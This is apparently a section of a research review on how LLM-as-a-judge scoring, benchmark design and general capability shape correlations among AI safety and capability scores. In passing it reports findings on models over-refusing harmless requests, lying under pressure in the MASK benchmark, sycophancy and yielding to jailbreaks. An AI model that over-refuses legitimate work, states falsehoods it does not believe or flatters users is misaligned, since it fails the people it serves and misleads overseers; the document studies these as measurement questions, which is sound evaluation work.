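Changing a judge's prompt can change the scores it gives to the same answers. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied three parts of a standard prompt for scoring answers from 1 to 5: the order of the rubric, the labels for the scores, and an optional reference answer. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers, for GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, which were usually the most and least stable of the five judges in the main results.

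| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Rubric listed in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these changes are probably noise, like those in Rao and Callison-Burch's repeated runs. Most of the rest were small. Reversing the rubric moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, and adding the reference answer moved them by 0.56.

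GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584, when the rubric listed scores from 5 down to 1. Including a reference answer with a score of 5 in the prompt gave some of the best agreement with human scores. Reference answers with lower scores were riskier, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give other answers the same score as the reference.

A high rate of changed scores does not by itself imply a spurious correlation, because a new prompt may only make the judge stricter or more lenient overall. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) reports that speaking politely or rudely to a judge of search relevance mainly changed how strict it was, with a smaller effect on how well it ranked results. Sunkavalli's audit showed that rewording a rubric can also change which judges are strictest.

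A change in strictness becomes a problem when the judge gets different prompts for different answers. Suppose an evaluator supplies a reference answer for every scenario, with a score of 3 in some scenarios and 5 in others, and uses it to score both safety and empathy. Both scores will tend to be lower in the scenarios where the reference has a 3, so they will correlate across responses. This will affect the models' averages much less if every model answers every scenario. Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving the reference answer the same score in every scenario.

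#### The same edit can affect criteria differently

Prompt wording affects some criteria more than others. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made three kinds of trivial edit to judges' prompts: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. For each version of a prompt, they estimated how much true quality varied among texts that received the same score. They then measured how much this spread changed between versions relative to its average, and treated a change of up to 0.10 as acceptable.

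When GPT-4o mini scored news summaries, a measure of the scores' precision was 0.04 for relevance and 0.06 for coherence, but 0.60 for fluency and 0.92 for consistency with the article. The same judge could be much steadier on some criteria than on others. The measure cannot show whether an edit pushes two scores up or down together.

More detailed instructions usually made scores more stable. They reduced GPT-4o's instability on the naturalness of dialogue from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the model to reason step by step reduced it further, to 0.01. But Llama 4 Scout's instability on coherence rose from 0.33 under the original prompt to 0.53 with step-by-step reasoning. Moving from a three-point scale to a five-point scale generally made scores more reliable, but moving to seven points brought no consistent improvement.

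These results support using a detailed rubric for each criterion, which may also make the judge rely less on a general impression. They do not show that detail reduces the correlation between criteria. When the judge scores several criteria in one request, one score can still anchor the next.

### Adjusting scores for style

Evaluators can also keep the same judge and try to remove the effect of style from its verdicts afterwards. The best-known example is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate how much length affects the verdicts, then predicts how often each model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

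A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose the regression gives

log odds of winning = 0.2 + 0.5 × extra length in hundreds of words

If the model's answers are typically 100 words longer than the baseline's, its log odds of winning are 0.7, a win rate of 67%. Setting the extra length to zero lowers the log odds to 0.2 and the win rate to 55%. About two-thirds of the model's apparent lead was associated with its longer answers.

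Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, offers a similar adjustment called style control. It accounts for length and markdown features such as headings, lists and bold text when it turns votes into rankings. Both methods adjust a single overall preference. An evaluator scoring several dimensions would need to estimate the effect of style on each score separately, because a judge may reward length more when scoring empathy than when scoring safety.

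An evaluator who wants to adjust a correlation can use the partial correlation, which describes how two scores relate among answers of the same length:

partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between the safety and empathy scores, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with length. If *r* is 0.50 and both *a* and *b* are 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.14/0.64, or 0.22, which is less than half of the original correlation.

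Some evaluators use a fixed penalty instead. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a tournament in which English answers of up to 300 words face no penalty, while an answer of 300 to 480 words has to be better by one level of preference to draw. This rule is easy to explain, but it does not adjust for how each judge already treats length. A judge such as Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned slightly against padding in Soumik's test, would in effect penalise long answers twice.

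### When style is part of the construct

Adjusting for style assumes that style is irrelevant to the construct, which is often false for safety and empathy. In the earlier example of the user whose father has died and who wants to double her sleeping tablets, a good answer might acknowledge her loss, ask whether she is thinking of harming herself, explain the risk and suggest whom to call tonight. Each of these makes the answer safer or more empathetic but also longer, so an adjustment for length would take away some of the credit. Adjusting for warmth is even harder to justify, because warm wording is arguably part of empathy in a text.

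Chen and colleagues define whether an edit preserves the construct relative to the criterion being scored, so making a text more formal should change its score for tone but not for accuracy. Even for scientific claims, their annotators could not agree on whether added detail was neutral, so the researchers had to drop both kinds of control edit that lengthened a sentence. In a follow-up batch of 46 longer sentences, one annotator thought that 32 claimed more than the evidence allowed, while the other two almost never thought so.

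Soumik also paired complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length, so that the longer answer was better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A length adjustment cannot distinguish these pairs from the padded ones, because it uses only the number of words.

Adjusting for length can even create a correlation between unrelated qualities. Suppose that safety and empathy are unrelated, that the judge measures both perfectly, and that each makes answers longer, so that *a* and *b* are again 0.60. The ordinary correlation is correctly 0, but the partial correlation is −0.36/0.64, or −0.56. Among answers of the same length, those with more safety advice have less room for consolation, so the two qualities appear to conflict.

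The regression cannot distinguish these situations because it uses only correlations, which do not show what causes what. Editing finished answers is more informative, because an evaluator can add repetition to an answer without changing its advice or consolation and measure how much each score rises. Subtracting that amount removes the reward for padding while keeping the credit for useful detail. Warmth is harder to edit this way because experts would first have to agree on which warm phrases are decoration and which are empathy. Telling the evaluated models to be warmer does not solve this, since the instruction may change their advice as well as their tone.

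## Do benchmarks agree because they share a concept or because they share a scoring method?

Two benchmarks tend to rank models more similarly when an LLM judge scores both than when both are meant to measure the same concept. Desai, Truong and colleagues report this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to dozens of benchmarks. The result is weaker than it looks, because every judged benchmark they kept measures how readily models refuse requests. The bias benchmarks in the study provide better evidence that a benchmark's design can matter more than its label.

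### Labelling and screening the benchmarks

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The models range from tiny open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and do not include today's strongest.

Benchmark papers describe their subjects in inconsistent terms, so the researchers took a short phrase from each paper and grouped similar phrases under one label, using the categories of Stanford's HELM project where those existed. For example, "content safety dataset" from one paper and "safety discrimination capabilities" from another both became "safety detection". This produced four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, such as bias, refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

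They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. They dropped four more after comparing their results with HELM's, which covered 14 of the same benchmarks and three of the same models. The two projects' results had an average rank correlation of 0.25 on those four benchmarks, compared with 0.74 on the other ten.

All four require free-text answers that match a key exactly, so a model can lose points for its wording. HELM shows models worked examples of the expected format, but Desai and colleagues did not. The instructions for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers such as "west north", which made them almost impossible to get right. Forty-seven models answered none of the 52 correctly.

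The 0.74 is weaker evidence than it seems, because with three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The researchers also dropped free-text benchmarks because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, so the four they kept were bound to agree. Only the six multiple-choice benchmarks really tested agreement.

### How well the rankings agreed

Desai and colleagues computed the correlation between the two model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. They then compared pairs that shared a label with pairs that did not.

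The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were near zero or negative, so two benchmarks labelled "bias" can rank the same models in unrelated orders.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. With summarisation excluded, pairs of benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly on average as pairs with the same label. The benchmarks converge without discriminating between abilities, so a high correlation between a reasoning score and a knowledge score is poor evidence that two separate abilities are linked. Some safety labels also correlated more strongly with capability than with one another.

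### One trait or two?

A ranking reduces each benchmark to one score per model. The researchers also analysed individual items on 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring, using a simple item response model:

log odds of passing an item = model's trait − item's difficulty

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this twice, once with a single trait per model and once with a separate trait for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict results they had held back.

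Suppose a model's trait is 1 on one benchmark and −1 on the other. Its chances of passing an item with a difficulty of 0 are then 73% and 27%. A single shared trait would put both near 50%, so two traits would predict better. If the trait were 1 on both benchmarks, a second trait would not improve the predictions.

The measure of prediction was AUC, the chance that the fitted model gives a randomly chosen pass a higher probability than a randomly chosen fail. Random guessing gives 0.5.

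| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differ from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differs from a knowledge benchmark. Knowledge benchmarks are a little more distinct as a group, since adding a second trait for two of them gains very little. Most of the gains from a second trait are small, with the last row as the clear exception.

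### Refusal against over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal scores correlate at −0.42 on average when higher means better behaviour on both. Models that reliably decline harmful requests also tend to decline harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same trade-off, and Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report in *SSP-Bench* that safety and over-refusal were strongly coupled across 24 models.

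The gain of 0.062 probably exaggerates how distinct the two qualities are. The item response model assumes that a higher level of a trait raises scores on both benchmarks. If caution alone made language models pass refusal items and fail over-refusal items, the item response model would still need two traits to fit the results. Desai and colleagues reversed some scores to avoid this problem when they paired privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks with capability benchmarks, but they don't mention doing so here.

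The correlation of −0.42 is more informative. It would be closer to −1 if models differed only in caution, so they probably also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones, which may mean that developers have reduced the trade-off.

Part of the negative correlation could come from the judge. Three benchmarks use the same judge to produce both a refusal score and an over-refusal score. If the judge counts hedged answers as refusals, a model that often hedges will gain points on harmful requests and lose them on harmless ones.

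### How the partial Mantel test works

To compare the effects of concept and scoring format, Desai and colleagues used a partial Mantel test. An ordinary regression across pairs of benchmarks would overstate the certainty of the result, because each benchmark appears in many pairs. The test has five steps:

1. Put the correlations between benchmarks in a square table, with one row and one column per benchmark.
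2. Make a second table with a 1 wherever two benchmarks share a concept and a 0 elsewhere, and a third table that does the same for format.
3. Fit a regression across all pairs: correlation = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × same concept + *b*₂ × same format.
4. Shuffle the benchmarks' names in the first table, moving each row together with its column, and fit the regression again. This breaks any link with concept or format but leaves the correlations themselves intact.
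5. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a coefficient at least as large as the real one.

The researchers defined format in two ways and got quite different results.

| Formats distinguished | Shared format | Shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact matching, free response with an LLM judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

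If we read the first row as ordinary regression coefficients, sharing a format raises the expected correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, and sharing a concept raises it by 0.138. In the second row, sharing a concept no longer raises it. The format coefficient is larger in the second row partly because multiple-choice and exact-match benchmarks rank models similarly, so treating them as different formats in the first row made the effect of format look smaller.

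The p-values for format were below 0.0001, but Mantel tests can make a result look too certain. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 25% to 40% of the time when the spatial pattern was strongest. Shuffling the data destroyed this spatial pattern, so the shuffled results varied too little. Controlling for distance did not solve the problem.

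Benchmarks cluster too. XSafety, for example, supplies one refusal score for English and another for three other languages. The p-values here are therefore probably too small, although the error rates from maps do not apply to benchmarks. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a coefficient of 0.526.

### Nine pairs of benchmarks

A bigger problem is that not every concept was measured in every format. According to the appendix of *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 12 of the 48 scores came from an LLM judge, and all 12 measure refusal or over-refusal. Refusal is the only concept with both judged and unjudged benchmarks, and only one of its ten benchmarks, SGBench-mcq, is unjudged.

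To analyse scoring format, the researchers selected the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. Twenty of these passed the screening, giving 190 pairs.

| | Both judged or both unjudged | One judged, one unjudged |
|---|---|---|
| **Same concept** | 65 | 9 |
| **Different concepts** | 26 | 90 |

All nine pairs in the top-right cell include SGBench-mcq, so the evidence on whether judged and unjudged benchmarks of the same concept agree depends on one benchmark. That benchmark is unusual because it requires models to choose between two options instead of responding to a harmful request. A model could recognise the right option and still comply when a user makes the request directly.

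In the bottom row, the pairs on the left may agree more simply because most of them compare one capability with another. Of those 26 pairs, 16 combine a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, while all 90 pairs on the right combine a capability benchmark with a judged refusal benchmark.

The regression could give nearly the reported result even if judges had no effect on rankings. Suppose, as an invented example, that capability benchmarks correlate at 0.6 with one another, judged refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.5 with one another, and correlations between the two groups are 0.1. Suppose also that SGBench-mcq behaves like a capability benchmark, because choosing the right option takes reasoning. The regression then gives 0.48 for shared format and −0.04 for shared concept.

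SGBench-mcq probably measures more than reasoning. It correlates at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks, but in the item-level analysis, adding a second trait improved predictions for those pairs by 0.030 and 0.035, more than for a typical pair of capability benchmarks.

The three-format result is somewhat more trustworthy because reasoning benchmarks include both multiple-choice tests, such as LSAT questions, and free-response tests, such as GSM8K. In that analysis, sharing a concept still predicts agreement between benchmarks after controlling for format.

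Desai and colleagues also checked whether the gap between the format and concept coefficients came from their default judge, Qwen3-30B. When they rescored four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B, the gap stayed at 0.58, so a quirk of Qwen3-30B is an unlikely explanation. The rescoring cannot rule out preferences that both judges share, and it does not supply the missing comparisons.

### Gender and race scores follow the benchmark

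The bias benchmarks come closer to a true multitrait-multimethod matrix because several of them score gender and race separately. Researchers can therefore compare scores for the same target across benchmarks and for different targets within one benchmark.

If the scores mainly reflected gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly instead, by 0.72 on average. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same type of bias must have been 0.28 or less.

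A general tendency to stereotype would make a model's gender and race scores similar within a benchmark, but it should also make different benchmarks agree, and they barely do. Differences in scoring may not fully explain the disagreement. One benchmark tests for stereotyped answers to questions, while another compares predictions about the incomes of men and women. These are different definitions of bias, so the benchmarks may be measuring different constructs rather than one construct badly.

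### Does BBQ measure bias or reasoning?

BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark. In a typical item, the passage says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct because the passage gives no information about strength. A model that relies on stereotypes might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

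Accuracy cannot distinguish these two models, so Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, introduced a separate bias score. For items like this one, it is

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 such items correctly. If 19 of the first model's 20 errors fit the stereotype, its bias score is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. If the second model's errors split evenly, its score is 0, even though its accuracy is the same. The bias score still depends on reasoning, because a model that makes no errors gets 0 whatever associations it has learned.

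In the other half of BBQ, the passage contains the answer, so accuracy depends largely on reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues found that models were at most 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average when the right answer matched a stereotype than when it contradicted one.

Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both halves of BBQ and tested whether the result behaved like a bias benchmark. Ignoring signs, its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), a difference they call the relabelling statistic. BBQ accuracy so ranks models more like a reasoning benchmark than like a bias benchmark. This matters because it was the only bias measure reported at the release of some recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

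"Reasoning" may be too specific a name for what BBQ accuracy measures, given that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could hardly be told apart. Scoring may also explain why BBQ accuracy correlates with the eight reasoning benchmarks, since they all use exact-match accuracy as it does, while most of the other bias benchmarks use measures such as differences between groups. The other bias benchmarks also agree poorly with one another, so BBQ accuracy could easily correlate more strongly with something else than with them. But the sample item gives a good independent reason to doubt that BBQ accuracy measures bias, since a model can get it wrong without being biased.

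The same test did not relabel everything. OR-Bench's over-refusal score stayed firmly with over-refusal, with statistics of −0.62 to −0.52 against three capability labels.

### The same question in two formats

Researchers can hold the concept fixed by giving models the same items in two formats. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with five models, scoring multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option and open-ended answers with an LLM judge. Open-ended scores were 4.8 percentage points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a sycophancy test, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a knowledge test. The response format and the scoring method changed together, so these figures combine both effects.

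The scoring rule alone can also change a study's conclusions. In the same project, replacing the LLM judge with a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Like a judge's severity, these shifts affect correlations only if they differ between models. The evidence on whether they change rankings is mixed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found identical model rankings under multiple choice and free response on 850 matched items. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that rankings changed considerably when models had to write their own answers. Both studies used questions with known answers, so their findings may not apply to refusal or empathy.

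### Labels that cover several behaviours

Weak agreement among safety benchmarks could also come from labels that are too broad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and compare such broad concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs.

Even a single refusal benchmark can combine different behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' results on HarmBench, whose items include direct harmful requests, harmful requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The same two LLM judges scored every item, so differences in scoring method cannot explain why the items behave differently.

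Stewart and colleagues' best one-trait model gave the actual held-out results a typical probability of 72%. A model with a separate trait for each kind of request raised this to 77%. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the language model memorised it. After they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved predictions slightly.

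Comparing benchmarks under a narrower label can increase their agreement. Deniz and colleagues compared an existing safety leaderboard, which averages nine tests, with newly generated harmful prompts. The two rankings put only 49% of model pairs in the same order, about what chance would produce. Seven of the nine tests measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other two measure whether their outputs contain harmful language. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the agreement to 84%. The researchers found this split while trying to explain why the overall rankings disagreed, so it needs confirming with new models and tests.

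## Could general capability or common training explain the correlations?

General capability probably explains part of the correlation among Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours, though the data leave its share very uncertain. In a rough calculation, holding capability constant lowers the average correlation from 0.54 to 0.33. Similar training by the same developers, or a shared judge, could produce the rest.

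Unlike a shared judge or prompt, capability and training can link the dimensions even if every score is sound. In the formula *r* = *tρ* + *m*, they affect the true correlation *ρ*, not the method effect *m*. Suppose capability correlates at 0.7 with true safety and at 0.6 with true empathy, and nothing else links the two. Then *ρ* is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Even with perfect measurements, safer models would tend to be more empathetic, although making a model more empathetic would not make it safer.

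Common training can produce a correlation in the same way. A developer with a large budget may work hard on both safety and empathy, so its models will do well on both even if the two require completely separate work.

### Correlated scores without a judge

Scores on different capability tests correlate positively even when no LLM judge is involved. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the accuracy of 591 models on 12 tests, from school mathematics to medical knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively (a positive manifold), with a mean correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

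Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those four factors produced negative variances, which are impossible. Their final model has a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, so a shared multiple-choice format may account for some of the correlation. The tests were also longer and more reliable than most tests for people, which typically correlate with each other at 0.45 to 0.50. The mean correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling the general factor intelligence, because the language models' scores may mostly reflect what they have learned.

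Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that capability is not a single thing. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks, whose scores had a mean correlation of 0.56, and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these factors explained 82% of the variance, but the factor model fitted poorly, and two companies had built 17 of the 29 language models.

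The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, and a general factor above them could explain those correlations. But a general factor can nearly always explain the correlations among only three factors, so this is weak evidence that one exists. BBQ and TruthfulQA, which evaluators often use as safety tests, had some of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, alongside mathematics. Desai and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about BBQ.

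More recent benchmarks show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. It warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

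*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reduced this problem by analysing each period separately. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Newer models may be more specialised, but four models are far too few to show it, since three components always explain all the variance among four models.

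### Which safety scores rise with capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability. They took the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as each model's capability score, then computed its rank correlation with safety scores across 26 chat models. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer.

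| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an LLM judge prefers | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer in the passage | Answers correctly | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
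| BBQ, answer not in the passage | Avoids stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability score explained 70.8% of the variance in the benchmarks that defined it, so a typical benchmark in that set correlated with the score at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708). By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look almost like capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with capability. They warn that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

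A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something else as well. More capable models may really be safer in some respects, and companies that spend more on capability may also spend more on safety training.

Capability also cannot explain positive correlations among all these benchmarks. If it were the only link between TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test, their scores would correlate at −0.54, the product of their correlations with capability (0.81 and −0.67). Yet in Petrova and Burden's newer sample, resistance to sycophancy loaded positively on the general factor. Differences between the two sycophancy tests may fully explain this, or developers may have begun training their models against sycophancy along with other faults.

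The choice of metric can determine how much capability enters a score. One example is calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better:

Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Two perfectly calibrated models can have different Brier scores. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time gets a worse score of 0.24. Across language models, performance on the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. Ren and colleagues recommend choosing metrics designed to exclude capability.

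### Separating honesty from knowledge

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to honesty. A typical truthfulness test gives higher scores to models with more factual knowledge. MASK first puts a model in a situation that gives it a reason to make a false statement, for example about the US poverty rate in 2020. The model then answers neutral questions about the same fact, and these answers show what it consistently treats as true. MASK counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, whether or not those answers are correct. A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answers with the facts.

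Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. An ordinary truthfulness score could therefore combine two qualities that change in opposite directions as training compute increases. Petrova and Burden cite MASK as finding that honesty does not correlate with general capability, but honesty's correlation with compute was clearly negative.

Part of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records no belief and therefore no lie. Suppose two models each lie half the time when they have a belief. A small model with beliefs about 60% of the questions would lie on 30% of them and get an honesty score of 0.70. A large model with beliefs about 90% would lie on 45% and get 0.55, a lower score only because it has beliefs about more of the questions.

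Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in honesty come largely from design decisions and fine-tuning. If so, developers' choices could raise honesty and other qualities together, even without a rise in capability.

### How much of the alignment factor is capability?

To check whether their general factor was simply capability, Petrova and Burden compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 of their 24 models. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in the factor.

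With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.40 to 0.88, so capability could explain between 16% and 77% of the variance in the factor. At the upper end, little of the factor could be attributed to alignment.

A partial correlation shows what this could mean for the behaviours themselves. It requires each behaviour's correlation with capability, which Petrova and Burden do not report, so the value used here is illustrative. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance, so a typical behaviour correlated with it at √0.602, or 0.78. If behaviours relate to capability only through that component, each correlates with capability at 0.78 × 0.72, or 0.56. This also assumes that every behaviour is typical and that the 19 models represent all 24. Two behaviours that correlate at 0.54 then have a partial correlation of

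(0.54 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.226 / 0.686 = 0.33

Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 0.72 changes the remaining correlation from 0.33 to 0.49 or 0.13. The index is also an imperfect measure of general capability, so this adjustment probably removes too little of capability's effect. If only 80% of the index's variance reflected general capability, the remaining correlation would be 0.24.

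The remaining correlation of 0.33 may still be an artefact of the method. A judge might prefer one company's tone to another's for reasons unrelated to capability, and controlling for capability would not remove that preference. In this example, capability contributes 0.56², or 0.31, to the original correlation of 0.54. If a shared method accounted for 23% of the stable variance, it would explain the rest without any direct link between the behaviours. That percentage is slightly above the range that Anand's results imply for current judges.

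### A factor model that includes model size

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a more systematic way to separate size from ability. An ordinary factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden capabilities plus measurement error. This structured capabilities model adds a second equation:

score = loadings × capabilities + measurement error

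capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in capability. The measurement error accounts for a task's quirks, such as confusing instructions, so that they do not count as ability.

Kearns applied it to 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, each score first went through a transformation:

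transformed score = log((accuracy − chance) / (1 − accuracy))

On a task with two options, chance is 50%, so 75% accuracy becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.39 and 99% becomes 3.89. This widens the differences between scores near 100%.

Removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The partial correlation formula gives this drop if each task correlates with size at about 0.55. Size therefore explains part of the positive correlation among tasks, but a substantial correlation remains.

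Kearns argues that the general factor in such data, including Ilić and Gignac's, is mainly a proxy for size. The main evidence is that a dominant factor disappeared in the structured model, but a comparison of three versions suggests a different cause.

| Scores | Model size included? | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
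| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor had split before size was added to the model, so the transformation must have caused the split. All three large factors still correlated with size. In exploratory factor analysis, the share of variance each factor explains depends partly on how the software rotates the factors, so an even split is not strong evidence against a general factor.

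Including size improved measures that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsened the absolute fit. Kearns also hid each task in turn and used the lowest 80% of its scores to predict the highest 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

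The structured model is a useful template, but Kearns tested no safety tasks and made no causal claim. Applying the structured model to Petrova and Burden's data would require a measure of scale other than parameter count, which many companies keep secret.

### Developers who train on everything

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons for a dominant capability factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

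The article finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component of the scores. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, which did well on agentic tasks and less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and a world with one strong general ability could still contain some specialisation.

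Alignment scores might likewise correlate because a single disposition makes a model both honest and resistant to manipulation, or because a company trains for each separately. In Petrova and Burden's published averages, the company that built a model accounts for about 85% of the variance in overall scores. If the 24 models were randomly assigned to nine groups of the same sizes, the groups would account for about 35%.

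Differences between companies could reflect training, capability, or a house style that the judge rates highly. Comparing models from the same company helps a little to separate these explanations. Mistral Large 3 scored slightly lower than Mistral Small 3.2 (2.92 against 3.05), which suggests that scale alone does not raise alignment scores. The largest Qwen3 model scored 0.46 points higher than the smallest, but that difference is smaller than the average gap of 1.5 points between Anthropic's models and Mistral's.

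Petrova and Burden found that the models they class as closed-source averaged 4.05, while open-source models averaged 3.41. They attribute the gap to greater investment in alignment training and in testing models with hostile prompts. That is plausible, but they did not compare training methods.

Training can also raise some scores while lowering others. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with language modelling. A training step that most developers use can therefore create positive correlations among some scores and negative ones among others.

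### When capability is part of the construct

Controlling for general capability assumes that it is separate from the quality being measured, which is doubtful for reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) notes that people associate reasoning with related capabilities such as broad knowledge and strong memory. If those links help define reasoning, as in Cronbach and Meehl's account, then removing everything reasoning shares with those capabilities removes part of the construct.

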